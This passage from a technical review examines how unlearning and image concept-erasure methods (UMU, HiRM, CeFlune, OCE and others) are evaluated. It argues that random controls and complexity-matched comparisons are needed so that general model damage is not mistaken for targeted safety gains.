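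Li and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For harmful retraining, they trained the model on 10% or 30% of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. For benign retraining, they used 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the forgotten facts. As the control, they trained separate copies of each model on four new tasks: classifying news, judging sentiment, matching paraphrases and solving school maths problems.

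On average, UMU lowered the scores for forgotten knowledge by 30.4 points after harmful retraining and 9.9 points after benign retraining. It also raised accuracy by 3.5 points on news classification, the new task also used to choose which version to release. These averages cover three unlearning methods, including RMU, on both models and both benchmarks. Averaging the published results for the other new tasks gives gains of 2.4 points for sentiment, 3.6 for paraphrases and 3.3 for maths.

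Unlearning had reduced the models' ability to learn, and UMU restored part of that ability. On TOFU, for example, Llama reached 86.7% on news before unlearning, 79.7% after RMU and 84.0% after RMU with UMU.

UMU only partly prevented relearning. TOFU scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording a reply reproduces, and answers to randomly mismatched questions score 19.7. After harmful retraining on about four questions, Llama scored 88.0 on the others with RMU alone and 52.3 with UMU, which is still above the mismatched score.

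The benign retraining result comes mostly from FaithUn, where the average reduction was 16.4 points, compared with 3.4 on TOFU. UMU had little relearning to prevent on TOFU, because benign retraining barely restored the forgotten answers even without it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a retraining method can't test robustness if it recovers nothing from any model.

### Changing only the reference

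The most important experiment compares the matched reference with the old one. Both versions trained against simulated relearning with the same forgetting term and selection, and differed only in whether the undefended copy received the recorded change. The table shows results for gradient difference, a simple unlearning method that raises the model's error on text to be forgotten and lowers it on text to be retained. "Relearning" is the score for forgotten knowledge after harmful retraining on 10% of the questions, and "accuracy" refers to news classification.

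| Benchmark and model | Relearning, no defence | Relearning, old reference | Relearning, matched reference | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, old reference | Accuracy, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama | 45.4 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 82.0% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| TOFU, Qwen | 44.8 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 84.0% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| FaithUn, Llama | 48.1 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 80.9% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
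| FaithUn, Qwen | 26.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 83.6% | 81.3% | 86.7% |

Relearning was about equally low with either reference. Scores for retained knowledge at release differed by about a point at most, so testing current ability would not have distinguished the versions either. Only the new task distinguished them. The model learned it less well with the old reference than with no defence, and better with the matched reference.

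This shows that a low relearning score can hide a loss of learning, and that the loss was unnecessary, because removing it hardly weakened the defence.

Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 3 on TOFU with Llama to test whether the old reference had simply been given too much weight. Relearning fell from about 44 to 10 with the old reference and from 43 to 11 with the matched one. Over the same range, news accuracy fell from 81.4% to 74.4% with the old reference but rose from 82.6% to 84.6% with the matched one. Raising λ therefore increased resistance to relearning with both references, but impaired general learning only with the old one. The lowest relearning scores are well below the 19.7 expected from mismatched answers, which could mean that retraining left the models writing very short or garbled replies.

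The model could still learn with the old reference. All three versions of Llama in the TOFU test started news training at about 61%, and they gained roughly 21 points with no defence, 18 with the old reference and 24 with the matched one. Harmful retraining raised their scores for forgotten knowledge by about 26, 5 and 7 points respectively. This puts t at roughly 0.2 for both defences, so most of the resistance was selective even with the old reference. The estimate is crude because classifying news and recalling facts are very different kinds of learning.

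The matched reference mainly prevents a loss. Much of the improvement over the undefended method comes from checkpoint selection, which means choosing the version that learns best. Without it, the matched reference beat no defence by only 0.4 to 1.6 points.

### Small models and doubtful numbers

The news accuracies seem to come from a test on only 256 articles, although the paper describes a test set of 7,600 and averages over three runs. Every news accuracy in the table, and all 24 behind the 3.5-point average, is a whole number of 256ths. A gain of 3.5 points would then be nine articles. Across the four rows, the matched reference gave 58 more correct answers out of 1,024 than the old one, which chance is unlikely to explain. The old reference gave 25 fewer correct answers than no defence, which could be chance.

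Some of the Qwen results also can't count as independent confirmation. For four of the methods on TOFU, all 16 scores for forgotten knowledge, before and after retraining, are exactly 0.68 points higher in Qwen than in Llama. Separate experiments on two models would not produce that pattern, so it looks like an error in preparing the source table. None of these 16 scores appears in the table above.

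Both models are small, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may relearn differently. Facts about two invented authors are also a poor substitute for hazardous knowledge, because the models learned them in five passes over a small dataset, while real biology is spread across many documents and connected to many other topics. FaithUn uses real facts, but at release every method scored 0% on multiple-choice questions about the facts to be forgotten. This is far below chance, so the models had probably learned to avoid the correct answers instead of forgetting them. Li and colleagues also tested UMU with RMU on WMDP, in the smaller Llama model only, and again found less relearning and better news classification, with slight losses in retained knowledge and general ability.

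None of the four new tasks involves learning facts about people. A defence could block the learning of any new biography without affecting news classification. Researchers could easily add a closer control with TOFU by inventing two more authors, teaching them to the defended and undefended models, and comparing how quickly each model learns them. A model that never saw the forgotten authors would also be a useful reference, and *Distance Is Not Enough* includes one. If a defended model learns the forgotten facts faster than this reference model, traces of them remain. If it learns them more slowly but learns the new authors at a normal rate, the defence is selective.

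## How often safety papers include a random control

General damage explains some of the reported gains in image and language models but not others. Studies with careful controls can't establish how often it does, because teams that run such controls are probably not typical. A reliable estimate would require applying the same untargeted test to every method in a random sample of papers. It is easier to check whether papers that propose a new method report the comparisons that would expose general damage.

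### A tally of five papers

The tally covers five concept-erasure papers from February to November 2026. HiRM (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026, *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*) retrains the first block of the text encoder. TICoE (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Text Prompts*) uses pictures as well as words to learn what to erase. OCE (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*) rotates the matrices that turn a prompt into attention keys. CARE (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026, *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*) leaves the weights alone and edits attention values while the model runs. CeFlune (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*) retrains a few parts of the model that respond to the concept.

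| Method and paper | What is random | Harmless comparison | Scores for individual concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiRM, Lee and colleagues | Direction of the push, in one version | Other styles and objects | Yes |
| TICoE, Li and colleagues | Nothing | Objects with a similar shape or setting | Yes |
| OCE, Sun and colleagues | Replacement concept, in one test | Other objects and celebrities | Yes |
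| CARE, Upman and colleagues | Concepts to protect, in one test | Other characters, styles and celebrities | Yes |
| CeFlune, Li and colleagues | Location of the edit, matched for size | Other styles and objects | Yes |

None of the five papers measures, in its main experiments, how much of the target concept disappears after an untargeted change to the model. When they randomise one part of the method, the rest still uses the target concept. The random baseline in SafeRoPE may have had the same problem.

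Comparisons between harmless concepts are better, because tests on objects, styles and celebrities use roughly similar prompts. For example, a photo of a bird is about as complex as a photo of an aeroplane. Four of the papers also erase nudity, but none of these four matches its nudity prompts with harmless prompts of equal complexity and rarity.

The tally is only an illustration, because the papers are not a random sample and all of them concern image models. Even in a random sample of five papers, finding no untargeted control would be consistent with about 45% of all papers having one.

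The lack of a random control also doesn't show that an intervention caused general damage. When Upman and colleagues erased the actor Bruce Lee, the CLIPScore for prompts naming him fell from 30.77 to 18.42, while the score for Tom Cruise stayed at about 31.1. A general loss of the ability to draw faces would have lowered both scores.

### Complete erasure in a broken model

One table in the CeFlune paper shows why a removal rate needs a second measurement. Li and colleagues erased nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish) from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They used 200 prompts for each concept and measured CLIPScore on 200 ordinary captions. The table shows averages over the six concepts, and its last two rows come from a separate test of random locations.

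| Version | Concept missing | CLIPScore, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2% | 25.75 |
| UCE | 68.7% | 25.65 |
| CeFlune | 96.8% | 24.57 |
| SAeUron | 100% | 14.07 |
| Random modules, same number | 67.1% | 25.09 |
| Random modules, similar number of weights | 74.5% | 25.16 |

SAeUron uses a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress features linked to a concept. Its 100% removal rate is the best in the table. But after it erased Van Gogh's style, the model also failed to draw the five ordinary objects in another test, including apples and dogs, 100% of the time, up from 0.7% for the original model. The removal rate is therefore not evidence that SAeUron targets the concept it is meant to erase.

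These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and unsuitable settings could cause such a collapse, so they don't prove that SAeUron always breaks the model. Damage also varied between models. ConceptPrune, which removes selected weights, had an average CLIPScore of 25.56 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 15.16 on Stable Diffusion 3, for which Li and colleagues had adapted the method themselves.

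CeFlune's average CLIPScore doesn't show that one of its six edited models was damaged. After CeFlune erased parachutes, the model was clearly worse at following ordinary captions, and its CLIPScore fell to 19.58. The models with the other five concepts erased averaged 25.57, almost the same as the original model.

In the first row, the original model missed the concept in 14.2% of test images, even though Li and colleagues had kept only prompts for which it produced the concept in all five trial images. This miss rate measures the selection effect that may also have inflated removal rates in the April study of nudity.

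### Random locations and random directions

CeFlune chooses where to edit by comparing the model's activity under two prompts, the name of the concept and an empty prompt. It records how each linear module (a weight matrix with its added constants) responds as a unit at every step of image generation, and averages the responses over 60 random starts for each prompt. It then selects the modules whose two response curves are not significantly correlated. For parachutes, it selected six modules.

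The random-location control retrained randomly chosen modules instead of CeFlune's. It achieved 64% of CeFlune's reduction when it retrained the same number of modules as CeFlune, and 73% when it retrained about the same number of weights. On a logarithmic scale, those shares are 29% and 37%.

These shares show that the training removes much of the concept almost wherever it is applied. They don't measure general damage, because the random modules went through the same training against the target concept. Their CLIPScores were also slightly higher than CeFlune's. Location mattered more under an attack that tunes an image's starting noise to bring the concept back. The attack succeeded 85% to 89% of the time against the random versions and 44% against CeFlune.

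HiRM, by Lee and colleagues, allows a comparison between random and meaningful directions. It adapts the unlearning method RMU to image models, training only the first block of the text encoder so that the last block's output for a nudity prompt moves towards a target. In one version, the target is random vectors. In the other, it is an encoding with a "nudity" direction subtracted, calculated from pairs of prompts with and without nudity.

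| Version | Nudity on I2P | FID | Attack prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.80% | not applicable | 67.9% |
| Random direction | 0.96% | 8.05 | 8.0% |
| Meaningful direction | 0.66% | 6.75 | 3.3% |

The last column uses 1,000 adversarial prompts from the MMA-Diffusion benchmark. On ordinary I2P prompts, the random direction reproduced 98% of the reduction. The remaining difference could be due to chance, and is about 14 images if each of the 4,703 prompts produced one. The meaningful direction did better against the adversarial prompts and changed ordinary images less.

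The random and meaningful versions of HiRM both train on words such as "naked" and "topless", so the text supplies the targeting, as it appears to do in RMU. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that 98% of HiRM's effect is general damage. Besides direction, the versions differ in training length, with 50 passes for the random one and 25 for the meaningful one, and in how Lee and colleagues scaled their targets.

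In OCE, the choice of replacement concept mattered far less than the choice of what to erase. OCE normally replaces an erased object with a related concept, such as an aeroplane with sky. With random replacements, a classifier still recognised the erased object in 6.2% of images, compared with 4.6% for the chosen replacements and 98.1% for the original model. Recognition of other objects stayed above 98% with both kinds of replacement.

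Random pushes can also severely damage the model if they are applied to the wrong part of it. In an earlier test, Lee and colleagues pushed the output of the text encoder's first block towards random vectors. Nudity on a subset of I2P fell from 24.8% to 0.75%, but CLIPScore on ordinary captions fell from 31.0 to 18.7. The two random methods have almost equally good nudity results, so the damage is visible only in the scores on ordinary captions.

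### Damage that average scores miss

All five papers report scores for individual concepts, which can show damage that scores on ordinary captions can miss. In the TICoE tests, Li and colleagues erased guns and then prompted the model for cameras, phones and umbrellas. Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also learns from images, lowered the success rate for cameras from 92.5% to 39.7%, while TICoE left it at 92.1%. Both methods had the same CLIPScore on ordinary captions, 30.4, because few of those captions involve anything resembling a gun.

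In an even clearer example, Sun and colleagues erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested whether a classifier still recognised those celebrities and 100 others.

| Method | Erased celebrities recognised | Others recognised | CLIPScore, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26.56 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.8% | 11.1% | 25.59 |
| RECE | 0.0% | 21.8% | 12.93 |
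| OCE | 3.4% | 94.4% | 26.33 |

Concept Ablation, which retrains the model to draw something more generic, lost nearly 90% of the celebrities it was supposed to keep, though its CLIPScore fell by only one point. The target seems to have been far too broad, so that the method removed the concept "celebrity" along with the 100 names.

RECE, which repeats UCE's kind of edit to resist attacks, shows the opposite pattern. Its CLIPScore collapsed, but the classifier still recognised more of the other celebrities than it did under Concept Ablation. It recognised the celebrity in none of the 500 images requested for erased celebrities and in about a fifth of those requested for the others. The edit was evidently still partly targeted even though it badly damaged the model, so a poor average score doesn't rule out targeting.

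OCE's 94.4% may be too favourable. The method takes a list of concepts to protect, and the paper's description suggests that this list contained the same 100 celebrities used in the test. A stricter test would use other celebrities that the method had not been told to protect.

### Correlation across models

Comparing many models can also reveal misleading safety scores. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on several capability benchmarks into one general capability score, then measured how closely safety benchmarks followed that score across dozens of models. Many followed it closely, so developers could present ordinary improvements in ability as progress on safety. General damage creates the reverse problem, in which a loss of ability looks like a gain in safety.

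When a safety score correlates strongly with general ability, an intervention that changes general ability may also change the score. But the correlation doesn't show why the score changed in a particular model. More capable models presumably know more hazardous biology, for instance, yet the CIR unlearning method removed such knowledge with almost no change in MMLU score.

A weak correlation between ability and refusal rates across models does not rule out general damage. The correlation may be weak because developers give their models different amounts of refusal training. Random steering still broke refusals within individual models.

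Comparisons across interventions have the same limitation. Among the 16 erasure methods and settings in the CeFlune comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4, those that removed more of the target tended to follow ordinary captions less well. The rank correlation between average removal and average CLIPScore is −0.71, or −0.64 without SAeUron.

This could mean that damage caused the removal, or that stronger edits increase targeting and damage separately. The exceptions matter when judging any single method. CPE, which attaches small trainable gates to the attention layers, removed the target from 82% of images and had a slightly higher CLIPScore than the original model. AEGIS, another retraining method, removed the target from fewer images and had a lower CLIPScore.

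### What a control would cost

Researchers could reasonably object that random controls take time and have no single correct size. The time required depends mainly on whether the control needs training. Adding random noise to a model's weights takes seconds, so nearly all the work is in generating test images.

For the CeFlune tests, each noisy copy would need 1,400 images: 1,200 for the six concepts and 200 for ordinary captions. Three noise levels with three random draws each would require 12,600 images. Generating them would take three and a half hours at about one image per second, the speed Li and colleagues report for TICoE on a single graphics card. AdvUnlearn took 53 hours to erase parachutes alone.

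Researchers could use the same noisy copies for every concept and method. Upman and colleagues took their baseline results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. All five papers include tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so one published set of noise results for that model could save other teams most of the work, provided they used the same prompts and detectors.

The objection is stronger for controls that require repeating the training. Training three random-location versions of AdvUnlearn would take about 160 hours per concept. Chat models can also need many random draws. If the effects of these draws vary as much as the effects of Kaya's six random weight changes, estimating the average effect to within 2 percentage points would take about 24 altered copies of the model.

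There is no single correct size for a random control, because changes that move the weights equally far can have very different effects. Sun and colleagues showed this, though only with example images of a cat. Halving every weight in the attention key and value matrices moved the weights by half their original length but barely changed the cat. A small rotation shared by a whole layer clearly changed the cat, and separate rotations of each column ruined the image. A rotation would have to exceed 29 degrees to move the weights as far as halving them.

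Researchers can avoid choosing one size by testing several and matching on damage instead. These invented results illustrate the idea:

| Random noise | Harmless images surviving | Harmful images surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 93% |
| Medium | 75% | 65% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% |

A method that leaves 75% of harmless images and 10% of harmful ones clearly does better than noise that removes as many harmless images, but a method that leaves 40% and 20% does no better.

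The cat pictures show that the type of noise still matters, so a careful study would use at least two types and harmless images as complex as the harmful ones.

Complexity-matched prompts are usually the better choice for a team that can run only one control, because they require no additional models. Komaei Koma and colleagues' rewritten nudity prompts, for example, would add only 200 images per method.
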